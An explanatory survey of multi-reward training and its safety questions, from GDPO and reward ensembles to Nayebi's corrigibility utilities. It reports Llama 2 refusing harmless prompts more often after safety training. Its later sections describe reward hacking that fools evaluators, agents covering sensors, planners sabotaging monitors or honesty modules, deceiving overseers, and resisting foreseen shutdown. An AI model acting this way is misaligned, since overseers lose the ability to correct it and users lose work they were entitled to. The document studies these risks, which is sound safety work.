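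Their model gives each possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. For two goals, with x and y as the first option's lead on each, the scores are

- first better: (x + y)/2
- second better: −(x + y)/2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ|x − y|/√2 + β

Suppose α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1. If one driving style scores 3 higher than another on both speed and safety, the judge prefers it with probability 0.84. If it scores 3 higher on speed but 3 lower on safety, the judge calls the two styles incomparable with probability 0.94.

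The added realism makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more goals, no model that behaves sensibly in these extreme cases can have a convex loss for every answer. Training can therefore settle on a solution that is only locally best. The paper is theoretical and doesn't show how the method would work for language models.

### One model or many?

Users of the same product may want different trade-offs between rewards. A developer could train one model for each trade-off, but three rewards with weights in steps of 0.1 give 66 combinations. In 2023, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed rewarded soups, a method that needs fewer training runs. They trained one model per reward from the same starting point and averaged the models' parameters. Averages with different weights often performed nearly as well as models trained specifically for each trade-off.

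A single model can also take the desired trade-off as an input, like the earlier agents that received reward weights alongside the state. NVIDIA's SteerLM (2023), for example, let users request levels of qualities such as humour. It learned from labelled answers, without reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* offers a coarser choice between three levels of reasoning effort. DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each level with its own length penalty, then combined them into one model.

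To combine specialists, both DeepSeek and Z.ai use on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns from how likely its teachers would have been to write the same tokens. In Z.ai's version, the signal for each token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is +0.69. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the signal is −1.39. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas a reward usually scores only the whole answer.

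DeepSeek replaced its earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten teacher models, and says this avoids the performance losses that mixed training and parameter averaging often cause. Z.ai trained its model on different objectives in sequence, found that later stages weakened earlier skills, and restored them with a final distillation stage. But Z.ai also trained on mathematics, science, code and tool use together and saw steady gains in all four, possibly because all four tasks reward correct answers.

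Distillation still requires weights, and DeepSeek's formula has one for each teacher. The weights matter little when a mathematics teacher and a coding teacher handle different prompts. But when two teachers, such as a helpful one and a cautious one, favor different responses to the same prompt, training needs a rule to resolve the conflict.

### When do the goals conflict?

Liu and colleagues' mathematics tests measure a conflict between correctness and brevity. Their 7-billion-parameter model gave these results on AIME, a difficult competition, and on MATH, an easier benchmark:

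| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over limit | MATH accuracy | MATH answers over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, brevity counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| GDPO, brevity counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% | 93.9% | 1.4% |

On MATH, the model learned to give shorter answers with almost no loss of accuracy, presumably because most of its reasoning there was unnecessary. On AIME, it lost accuracy when it gave shorter answers, unless training combined GDPO with the conditional reward. With that combination, it scored 2.3 points higher than the original model, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem test. However, 12.3 percent of its answers exceeded the length limit, so the combination reduced the conflict between brevity and accuracy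 but did not eliminate it.

The results for helpfulness and safety are similarly mixed. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models did better on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, so part of the conflict between the two goals came from the limits of small models. When Meta added more safety data to Llama 2's training, average helpfulness held steady, but the model more often refused harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about a cocktail called a "bomb". The refusal rate on these prompts rose from 15 to 27 percent, but they are too rare to have much effect on the average.

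Safety can also conflict with reasoning. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that safety training made reasoning models less accurate, and called the loss a "safety tax". *SafeWork-R1* found that, conversely, models tended to lose their safety training when they later learned complex tasks. The laboratory therefore trained general ability first, then safety, values and general ability together. The final model improved on its starting point by an average of 46.5 percent on safety benchmarks and 13.5 percent on general ones.

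Those gains show that a model can improve on both kinds of test, but not that the four-part reward caused the improvement, because the model also learned from worked examples and went through several other stages of training. The starting model also had room to improve on both. A model that already does as well as it can on one goal is more likely to have to get worse at it to improve on the other.

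## Do several signals curb over-optimisation and harmful side effects?

A reward can cover only what its designers measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box, and so will probably knock over a vase in its path. Researchers call it over-optimisation when an agent pushes a reward so high that the things the reward was meant to measure get worse.

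Several signals might curb over-optimisation and harmful side effects in two ways. Designers can add a signal for whatever the original reward left out, and they can bound each signal so that the agent gains nothing by pushing it to an extreme.

### What happens to an omitted attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how much harm can result when a robot's reward omits some of what a person cares about. In its model, the person cares about L attributes of the world, but the reward depends on only J of them (J < L). The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The reward always rises with the attributes it includes, and the robot keeps optimising until the reward can't go any higher.

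Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, and the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement.

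| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest reward | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first and then does harm. The harm is limited here because the constraint keeps every attribute within a fixed range. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers worse cases, in which optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes utility below any level one cares to name. It needs two conditions:

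- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually have this effect.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage.

For example, suppose the delivery robot's parcels p and comfort c can add up to at most 10, and the designers' utility is −e^(−p) − e^(−c). Setting both to 5 gives a utility of about −0.01. A robot rewarded only for parcels might move to p = 15 and c = −5, where utility is about −148, and then to p = 20 and c = −10, where it is about −22,000. If utility were p + c instead, it would stay at 10 throughout. That version fails the first condition, because the robot can trade comfort for parcels forever without lowering utility.

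The theorem still applies if the designers add a channel for comfort but leave out noise, which they also care about. It guarantees eventual harm whether the reward covers 1 of 100 attributes or 99 of them. But it describes what happens in the limit and doesn't specify how quickly the harm occurs, so rewarding more attributes may still delay it.

The theorem no longer applies if the channels are bounded, because its proof assumes a reward that always rises with the attributes it includes. A robot rewarded for making exactly eight deliveries a day has no reason to sacrifice people's comfort for a ninth. However, it still gets the same reward whether it delivers the eight parcels politely or makes people jump out of its way.

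Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies that don't require the reward to include every attribute. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, so that a suitably chosen reward rises only when utility does. They concede this is difficult because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. In the second, the person keeps revising the reward to cover the attributes that currently matter most. This is guaranteed to help only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the pace of the revisions.

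With both remedies together, a reward that covers just two attributes at a time is enough to reach the best possible state. At each revision, the person picks the attributes currently worth the most and the least for the resources they use. In this model, being able to change which attributes the reward covers matters more than covering many at once.

### Side effects as a separate channel

Designers can add one general reward channel that penalises disturbance instead of listing every attribute. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested penalising changes to the environment or giving the agent a limited budget of impact. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues built agents with a disturbance channel in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021). The agent loses reward on this channel when it disturbs something and gets the reward back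 if it restores what it disturbed. One version of the agent first brings the side-effect value up to a set threshold and then maximises the task reward.

They judged each agent by a hidden score that captured what the designers really wanted. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, later used four of the same small grid worlds:

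- In Doors, the agent can reach its goal in 6 moves by leaving doors open behind it, in 8 by closing them, or in 10 by going around.
- In Sokoban, a box blocks the way. The quick solution pushes it into a corner for good, while a slower one can be undone.
- In Breakable Bottles, the agent delivers two bottles. If it carries both at once, it may drop one, which breaks.
- Unbreakable Bottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.

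Smith and colleagues compared the threshold rule with a weighted sum and with a softer version of the minimum rule, which they call soft maximin. It transforms the value x of each channel and then adds the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

A value of 3 counts as 1.4, but a value of −3 counts as −19.1, so large losses weigh far more than equally large gains. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes and then ran 100 more without learning, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. These are the average hidden scores after learning:

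| Task | Weighted sum, equal weights | Threshold rule | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −4.0 | 40.0 | 4.4 |
| Breakable Bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |

The Doors result can be checked by hand. Closing the doors earns 43 points on the task channel and 0 on the side-effect channel. Leaving them open saves two moves and earns 45 and −1. The weighted sum is 43 for closing the doors and 44 for leaving them open, so the agent leaves them open. Soft maximin gives 3.8 for closing them and 2.1 for leaving them open, so the agent closes them.

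When Smith and colleagues multiplied the side-effect channel by 100, the weighted sum matched the threshold rule's best scores on all four tasks. The experiments therefore give good evidence for adding a side-effect channel with enough influence, but little evidence that designers need a non-linear rule to combine it with the task reward.

Soft maximin's main advantage was faster learning. During learning, it averaged 6.5 on Breakable Bottles, compared with 1.8 for the threshold rule, and it was slightly ahead on Doors and Unbreakable Bottles. While a threshold agent is still exploring, every action that would finish the delivery may carry too much risk of breakage, so the agent stalls. In some runs, the threshold agent's task score stopped improving around episode 2,000 and didn't catch up until around episode 4,000. On Sokoban, soft maximin did much worse both during and after learning,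 although the paper's abstract says it reached the same optimal performance.

Weighing losses heavily doesn't cap gains. In another test, agents had to balance food, drink and gold, and the researchers kept raising the value of the gold. At the highest value, the soft maximin agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting gold and ended up with slightly less food and drink. An agent whose transformed rewards had an upper limit spent 40 steps on gold. Smith and colleagues count the extra gold as an advantage, but a designer worried about over-optimisation might prefer the limit.

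In the four low-impact tasks, the side-effect channel measured the same kind of disturbance that the hidden score penalised, so the results show whether an agent avoids a side effect it can measure, but not what happens to attributes that no channel measures. Smith and colleagues hope that several channels will also limit over-optimisation, but leave that to future work.

### Language models with several targets

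In those grid worlds, a fixed rule enforced the trade-off between channels. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models balance several goals when they only read the rewards as text. It removes all spatial complexity, so the model only has to decide how much of each resource to take. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) had earlier proposed multi-objective safety benchmarks based on similar principles from biology and economics.

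Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four tasks, with 10 runs of 100 steps per model. At each step, the model received its full history and a separate reward for each goal, and output one or two whole numbers.

Both models could usually keep a single level near its target, but with two independent levels they sometimes pushed one far beyond its target. Each unit consumed earned 1 point, and once a level was more than 10 away from its target of 100, each unit of deviation brought a 10-point penalty. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption by 5 units on most steps, and by step 99 the level was 10,984 above the target. On that step it consumed 325 units, earning 325 points and a penalty of more than 100,000.

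Another task gave the model up to 10 units per step to divide between two running totals. Each added unit earned less as a total grew, and imbalance between the totals was penalised. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with sensible splits but soon put everything into the first total, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. Its last 10 units earned about 0.9 points, whereas adding them to the second total would have earned 6.3. The imbalance penalty on that step alone was 460 points. Stating in the prompt that the totals had to be balanced improved performance, but the failures still occurred.

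Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble a runaway optimiser. They suggest several possible causes, including that models copy the pattern of their own earlier answers and that their training combined goals in a weighted sum. The regular steps of 5 look more like copying than maximisation. GPT-4o mini's behaviour in a harvesting task also looks more like copying, because it kept cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units even after the stock had reached its maximum and it could have taken more.

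BioBlue gives examples of failures but no failure rates, and the models succeeded throughout some runs. The rewards were only text in the prompt and never changed the models' parameters, so the paper doesn't test training on several channels. It does show that a model can be shown separate, accurate rewards and still pursue one goal in a way that greatly harms another.

### Several graders for one quality

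Developers can also use several signals to measure the same quality more reliably. In an ensemble, they combine the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them. If an answer exploits a quirk in one reward model, the others may still give it a low score.

Averaging the models' scores reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. Suppose each model's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 4 models cuts that to 0.5, and averaging 16 cuts it to 0.25. But if all 16 also overrate long answers by 0.5, so does the average.

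*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for the language model trained on the ensemble. If the reward models are unbiased, the trained model's expected true reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models. If they share a bias, training converges to the policy that is best under the biased average.

Experiments agree with the theory. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training, presumably because the members had less in common. Several exploits still worked against both kinds. Diversity also takes more computing time. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, in which the members share most of one network and differ only in their last layer. It also cites work in which members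 with small trainable add-ons resisted exploitation better than members that differed only in their last layer.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned mathematics without access to correct solutions. Either the model itself or a group of models judged its answers, and the judgements supplied the reward. With several evaluators, the reward rose more smoothly than with one, and accuracy improved at first. After longer training, the combined reward kept rising while accuracy on grade-school problems fell, as it had when the model judged itself. The model had apparently found ways to answer that misled all the evaluators. The decline was easy to detect because the tests used simple problems with known answers. Developers may have no such check for open-ended work that people grade with rubrics.

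An ensemble can't supply a missing attribute either. Sixteen reward models that all score helpfulness still measure nothing about privacy.

### Does a set-point make an agent modest?

A set-point bounds a channel directly, because exceeding the target counts as worse. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that an agent with set-points therefore has nothing to maximise without limit. This is true of the quantity that has the set-point, but not necessarily of the resources an agent could use to control it.

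Suppose the delivery robot must keep its battery within a certain range, and each charger is out of order on 10 percent of days, independently of the others.

| Chargers secured | Chance that at least one works | Gain from the last charger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |

A robot that maximises its chance of staying in range always gains a little by securing one more charger, and perhaps by keeping other robots away from its chargers, because no number of chargers makes success certain. There is therefore no limit to how many chargers it will seek, even though its target is bounded.

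Safety researchers have made this point about other bounded goals. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues recount Steve Omohundro's example of an agent whose goal is to win chess games. It can't do better than win, but it might still try to take over other computers to play slightly better. Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check its count.

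One natural response is to penalise resources on another channel. If each charger carries a penalty of 0.01, the benefit of a second charger outweighs the penalty but the benefit of a third does not, so the robot stops at two. But the penalty has to cover everything the robot might accumulate. If it covers only chargers, the robot could hoard spare batteries instead, which is the omitted-attribute problem again. Set-points on the resources themselves, which would make a third charger too many, have the same weakness.

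Designers could also tell the robot to stop once its chance of success reaches 99 percent. It would then have no reason either to secure a third charger or to avoid doing so. A general side-effect channel would give it some reason to avoid this, provided the channel registers taking control of chargers as a disturbance to the building.

None of the experiments described here tests these replies. In BioBlue's tasks with set-points, random events shift the levels from step to step, so even the best possible choices leave some deviation. A more capable agent might try to control whatever causes those shifts, but the models in BioBlue could only choose how much to consume.

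### How channels fail

An agent that adds its channels together can do well by exploiting whichever one is easiest to raise. Suppose it finds a trick that lifts its style score from 3 to 100. In an equally weighted sum, that gain would offset a loss of 97 on safety. With soft maximin, the gain counts for only 3.2, which offsets a fall in safety from 0 to about −1.4. Soft maximin therefore allows much less harm to be offset by style, but it still allows some, and a larger style gain would offset more.

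A channel can also be too small to affect what the agent does. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the side-effect channel by 0.01, agents using the weighted sum, the threshold rule and soft maximin all left the doors open and pushed the box into the corner. The threshold rule failed because its threshold suited only the channel's original scale. Multiplying the channel by 100 caused the opposite problem in Unbreakable Bottles, where a dropped bottle does no lasting harm. The threshold agent's score fell from 43.6 to 37.8, and soft maximin's fell to 39.4. In their essay on multi-objective safety, Smith and colleagues say that designers have to choose relative scales for the channels, and ask whether an agent could learn them.

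Under the minimum rule, one faulty channel can keep an agent from doing its task. If the robot's comfort sensor sticks at 0, the robot gains no reward by delivering anything. Soft maximin copes better with a stuck sensor, because a constant reading adds the same amount to every option, but worse with a noisy one. If the true value is −10 and the sensor reads −11, the total changes by about 38,000, which would outweigh any realistic gain on the other channels.

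Threshold rules are sensitive to small errors near the threshold. If an action needs a safety value of at least 4 and its true value is 3.9, an overestimate of 0.2 makes it look acceptable. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues found that noisy value estimates interfered with their non-linear rules. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* identifies sensitivity to overestimation as a general weakness of these agents.

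Sensors can also fail after training. An ordinary agent no longer needs its reward once it has stopped learning. But *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that agents still need rewards if they base their choices on the rewards they have collected so far, as some non-linear rules require. For example, a robot that has to balance parcels and comfort within each day can't decide what to do in the afternoon unless its comfort sensor worked in the morning.

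Conflict between channels causes further problems. With enough channels and a cautious enough rule, every action may look worse than doing nothing. Smith and colleagues suggest in their essay that an agent could respond to such paralysis by asking a person for help. They also warn that an agent might raise its overall expected reward by disabling one of its channels. For example, if the robot covered its comfort sensor, it would stop losing points for near misses and could deliver more parcels. Agents with a single reward may also tamper with it, but an agent with several may switch off one channel to do better on another.

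## Do several signals make an agent easier to understand, correct and stop?

An operator who inspects a single-reward agent finds one value for each plan. If the delivery robot gives a plan a value of 6, the operator can't tell from that number whether the plan delivers parcels or covers the comfort sensor. With separate rewards, the operator might learn more from the values and find it easier to correct the robot.

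### A value for each channel

In 2021 Steven Byrnes proposed a simple way to do this in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*:

1. The program gives the agent each part of the reward separately instead of adding the parts together first.
2. The agent learns a value for each part from that part's own prediction error.
3. To compare plans, it adds up the values and picks the plan with the highest total.
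4. To train its policy, it adds up the prediction errors and uses only the total, as a single-reward agent would.

The agent behaves as it would with one reward, but its overseers can see which reward each plan serves. Suppose the robot also earns reward when office staff press a button to rate it.

| Plan | Parcels | Battery | Ratings | Total | Total without ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver to the third floor | 5 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
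| Linger at reception | 1 | −1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The robot stays at reception because it expects good ratings there. If the operators decide the ratings channel was a mistake, they can leave it out of the total, and the robot will prefer the third floor the next time it compares the two plans.

A single-reward agent would take longer to change. With one-step updates, a changed reward affects stored values one step further back each episode, so a choice 20 steps before the reward keeps its old value for the first 19 episodes. Byrnes compares this to a car whose wheels respond late to the steering wheel. A commenter on the essay pointed out that an agent that plans would also change at once. The proposal therefore helps most with agents that rely on stored values.

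Byrnes estimates that a network with 20 value outputs would need only a few percent more computation than a network with one, because it is barely larger. Commenters noted that successor features already work in a similar way, and that the developers of OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, used extra prediction outputs mostly for diagnosis.

The fourth step leaves old habits in place. After the operators drop the ratings channel, the robot's policy still favours driving to reception, because earlier training strengthened that choice. Byrnes accepts this but argues that the robot would keep considering reception out of habit and then reject it once it compared values. He adds that the most dangerous plans are new ones that an agent has to evaluate before it acts.

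That defence works only for agents that use value estimates to choose their actions. Many trained policies produce actions directly, so dropping a channel wouldn't change their behaviour until they were trained further. Language models trained with GRPO don't learn a value function, so operators have no value estimates to reweight.

### Do people understand the agent better?

In 2019, Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues developed a way to explain an agent's choice by comparing the values of two actions in each channel. The method looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, which keeps the explanation short even if the agent has dozens of channels. In the earlier example where the robot met a crowd, the side corridor was 1 point worse than the main one for parcels, 1 point worse for the battery and 5 points better for people. The advantage for people is enough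 by itself, since 5 is more than the combined disadvantage of 2.

In the same year, Andrew Anderson and colleagues tested such explanations on 124 people who weren't AI experts. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected, some saw maps of the parts of the screen that most affected its choice, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

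In 2022, Yael Septon and colleagues reported a more favourable result, finding that separate rewards were more useful than a summary of the agent's behaviour for working out its priorities.

These studies suggest that people can learn something about an agent from its separate rewards, at least in games where the rewards are what they appear to be. They didn't test whether overseers could spot a harmful plan, or whether the explanations would still help if the agent had an incentive to mislead overseers.

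A channel's label can also mislead an overseer. If the robot correctly predicts what it would gain by covering its comfort sensor, it will give that plan a high value on the people channel, and the overseer may conclude that the plan is good for people.

The learned values can also differ from the reward that trained them. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of an addictive drug, which would produce a high reward in the brain. Many people avoid it anyway because they have learned to value not being addicted, and some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the drug's reward.

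An artificial agent's values may similarly be wrong about a plan unlike anything it has tried. The prediction error will correct them after the agent carries out the plan, but that is too late if the plan was to rewrite its own reward or copy itself to another computer. Byrnes never presented separate values as a full solution, and in the 2021 essay hoped only to make the value system "less than totally useless for interpretability".

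### Review and adjust

Vamplew and colleagues propose making correction a regular part of using an agent. The agent learns policies for many trade-offs, then follows the policy that best fits the current utility function. An overseer reviews the results and makes changes, either after an incident or during a routine inspection.

The right change depends on what went wrong. Suppose staff complain that the delivery robot frightens them:

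- If the robot knew it was passing too close but gave comfort too little weight, the overseer can select a gentler policy without retraining.
- If the robot underestimated the discomfort it would cause, it needs more training.
- If people are complaining about noise and no channel measures noise, the designers have to add one.

One reason for this arrangement is that engineers are rarely ethicists or lawyers, and often aren't responsible for using the system. The people who are responsible need to see the available trade-offs. Vamplew and colleagues also want the agent to hand decisions back when it can't tell which trade-off people would prefer. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should contact a person or shut down safely. But if the parrot flies into the production line,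 the system may have to act at once and report its decision for review.

The paper proposes this but doesn't test it. The proposal also relies on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, which can fail if all its estimates agree on the same wrong answer. The reviewer may be a person, another AI or the agent itself, and an agent that reviews its own work may repeat its mistakes.

Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit. A superhuman agent might have the motive and ability to deceive its overseers, or its reasoning might be too complex for people to follow. They still think oversight is worth attempting, and they expect an agent with several objectives to be more transparent than one with a single objective. They don't claim this would guarantee control.

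### Ranking obedience above the task

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Nate Soares and colleagues set out criteria for this in 2015. The agent must shut down when asked, must not interfere with the off-switch or trigger its own shutdown, and must create only agents that also accept shutdown. Otherwise it should pursue its normal task.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) tries to meet these criteria with five separate utilities. In its game, an assistant can act immediately and disable the off-switch, propose an action and wait for approval, or shut itself down. If it waits, a person either approves the action or turns the assistant off.

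| Rank | Utility | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down |
| 2 | Switch access | Minus any change in the chance that the off-switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | Minus the average change in a range of other measures, compared with doing nothing |
| 5 | Task | Between −B and B |

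The program multiplies these scores by weights a₁ to a₅ and adds them up. The weights imitate a strict ranking if each is larger than the next and

a₁ > a₃ + a₄/2 + Ba₅

a₃ > a₄/2 + Ba₅

a₄ > 2Ba₅/c

where c is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero. With B = 1 and c = 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. Acting without approval costs the assistant 68 points on deference. The most it could gain from truthfulness, impact and the task combined is 44 + 21 + 2 = 67, so it waits.

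Nayebi proves that under these conditions the best policy for a single round always waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone, speaks truthfully and keeps its impact to a minimum, and then does as well as it can on the task within those limits. The theorem shows that the assistant will wait for approval, but it assumes that the switch works, because under the rules of the game a person's decision to turn the assistant off always takes effect once the assistant has waited.

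As shown earlier, a large weight may not have the same effect as a ranking when harm is only possible. Deference avoids this problem because it scores the assistant's own choice, which is certain. Low impact still has the problem because a risk of one in 100,000 might add a penalty of only 0.00001, and a₄ would then have to exceed 200,000. Nayebi suggests either rounding small penalties up to a fixed minimum or ignoring those below a threshold. The second option would let the assistant take small risks without penalty.

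Another theorem allows for errors. If the learned total is never wrong by more than ε₁, and the assistant's plan falls short of the best possible total by at most ε₂, then

probability of failure ≤ (ε₂ + 4ε₁) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

The Δs are safety margins that depend on the weights. In the example they are 1, 21 and 0.1, so the second bracket is about 11. With a combined error of 0.01, the probability of failure is therefore at most about 11 percent.

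The paper's abstract describes the error as an average (mean-squared error), but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every situation. If a learned truthfulness score counts even one lie as truthful, the total in that situation is wrong by 44 points, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker than it first appears. It requires each margin to exceed the largest difference that later rewards could make:

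2(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + Ba₅) × γ/(1 − γ)

Nayebi states in an appendix that designers can choose weights that meet all these conditions only if γ is below one third. The strict ranking lowers that limit to 1/9, because the low-impact margin is never more than a₄, while the first four weights add up to more than 4a₄. A reward two steps away would then count for at most about 1 percent of its value. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when γ is higher, but a cap on the total reward per step would also cap the margins, so clipping couldn't satisfy the condition at γ = 0.5 or above. The proof therefore doesn't cover an assistant that looks further ahead, though such an assistant won't necessarily misbehave.

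Obedience doesn't guarantee good results either. Nayebi gives the example of a person who approves everything, including harmful actions. In a single round, people benefit on average if they always turn the assistant off when its action would be worse than shutdown. Over many rounds, the published bound guarantees a benefit only if every safe round achieves the maximum task score and there are no errors.

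Nayebi also proves that a single reward can't meet all the criteria in environments where an agent can replace its rewards with a number more than twice the normal maximum, and where catastrophes earn positive reward. But the five-part total is also a single number, so its protection comes from what the parts measure and how they are weighted. Keeping the parts separate mainly makes the total easier for people to write and check.

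To get this protection, the assistant has to request approval for every action. It also loses points for shutting itself down, even in a situation like the loose parrot, where Vamplew and colleagues would want it to do so. Nayebi doesn't present the design as ready for current language models and reports no experiments.

If an attacker rewrites the utilities, the guarantees no longer hold. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever misbehave. A program can still check efficiently whether an agent will misbehave within a limited number of steps.

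### Different rewards for different parts of one mind

Nayebi's assistant chooses its words and actions to maximise the same total. Byrnes argued in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) that some parts of a mind should not share a reward. In the songbird described earlier, a single reward can't serve both the circuit that sings and the circuit that decides how to spend the day. The singing circuit should get more reward for a better song, but the deciding circuit should get more reward for practising when the song is bad, because a bad singer needs more practice.

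A shared reward can also lead to wishful thinking. Byrnes imagines a camper who hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. If his brain then adjusted every connection to make such bad experiences less likely, he would sensibly be less keen to camp there again, but he would also be less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound or to recognise a spider. Perception therefore needs a training signal that rewards accuracy, whether the news is good or bad. In the delivery robot, the penalty for near misses should train the driving policy but not the network that detects people.

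Byrnes applies the same reasoning to honesty. If the same reward trains an AI's planning and its speech, an AI trying to invent a better solar panel may choose words that manipulate people into helping. Byrnes suggests giving the part that chooses words its own reward for clear and honest communication, but has no specific plan for doing so. The speech part would also depend on information from the planning part, so it might say false things even if it were trained to be honest.

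An agent's parts can have different rewards without working against each other. A person can use a chess program that isn't designed to promote human welfare, and nobody would want to see what they hope for instead of what is there. But Byrnes warns that one part of a capable agent might learn to trick or hack another. A planner rewarded for finishing the solar panel has an incentive to undermine an honest speech module, just as it would an outside monitor.

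Byrnes uses the name "Fraught Valley" for the most dangerous period of training, when the planner may be capable of sabotage but doesn't yet have good motives. Before this period, the planner is too incompetent to sabotage anything. After it, if training succeeds, the planner understands why the other parts exist and wants to keep them. Byrnes wants developers to shorten the Fraught Valley by making the other parts harder to corrupt and instilling good motives earlier. Several signals can create checks inside an agent, but developers have to protect those checks from the agent's own planning.

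### Many signals under user feedback

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose using many more signals. They argue that agents can't move far beyond human knowledge if people judge every answer in advance, and should instead learn from measurable consequences, such as exam results, energy use or carbon dioxide levels.

One network would combine these signals into a scalar reward that suits the user's goal. If someone asked to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would then adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user said they were. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback at the top and measured signals below. Both helped write "Reward is enough", and this plan still gives the agent a single reward, computed from many signals.

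In the reply, Byrnes objects that adjusting the combination doesn't help if every available combination is dangerous. An agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker. Suppose honest coaching scores 8 for steps and 7 for sleep, while the shaker scores 10 and 7. Honest coaching then loses under any positive weighting of the two scores. A satisfaction channel could reverse this if the user noticed the trick and gave a low rating, but an agent that could hide the trick or pressure the user into a good rating would still prefer the shaker.

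Silver answers part of this objection in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, saying that a system that caused distress by making too many paperclips would receive that feedback and choose a different combination of signals. Silver also says that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes agrees that developers can correct today's agents by watching them, switching them off and changing the reward. He and Silver disagree about agents that plan well enough to expect these corrections. An agent that foresees a shutdown can treat it as an obstacle and behave well until nobody can stop it.

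This argument concerns agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. Byrnes thinks current language models are different because they take much of their behaviour from human writing. Rewarding agents only for short-term results might also reduce the danger, but the agents would then lack the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

Byrnes concludes that nobody has yet found a safe reward function for a powerful agent of this kind, and by December 2025 was calling for a new research field on designing one. Byrnes complains that reinforcement learning textbooks explain at length how to maximise a reward but contain very little about which reward to choose.

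Adding a separate reward signal for honesty may not make an agent honest. A penalty for lying applies only when someone detects the lie, so it may teach the agent to avoid getting caught. Byrnes is interested in rewards that depend partly on what an agent is thinking, and suspects that human social feelings work this way. Such a reward could penalise a lie that nobody else noticed, but it would also give the planner an incentive to disguise its thoughts.

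### Who controls the weights?

Anyone who can adjust the weights on an agent's signals can change its behavior without retraining it. If a manager sets the delivery robot's weight on comfort to zero, the robot will immediately start rushing past people. An attacker with the same access could make the same change.

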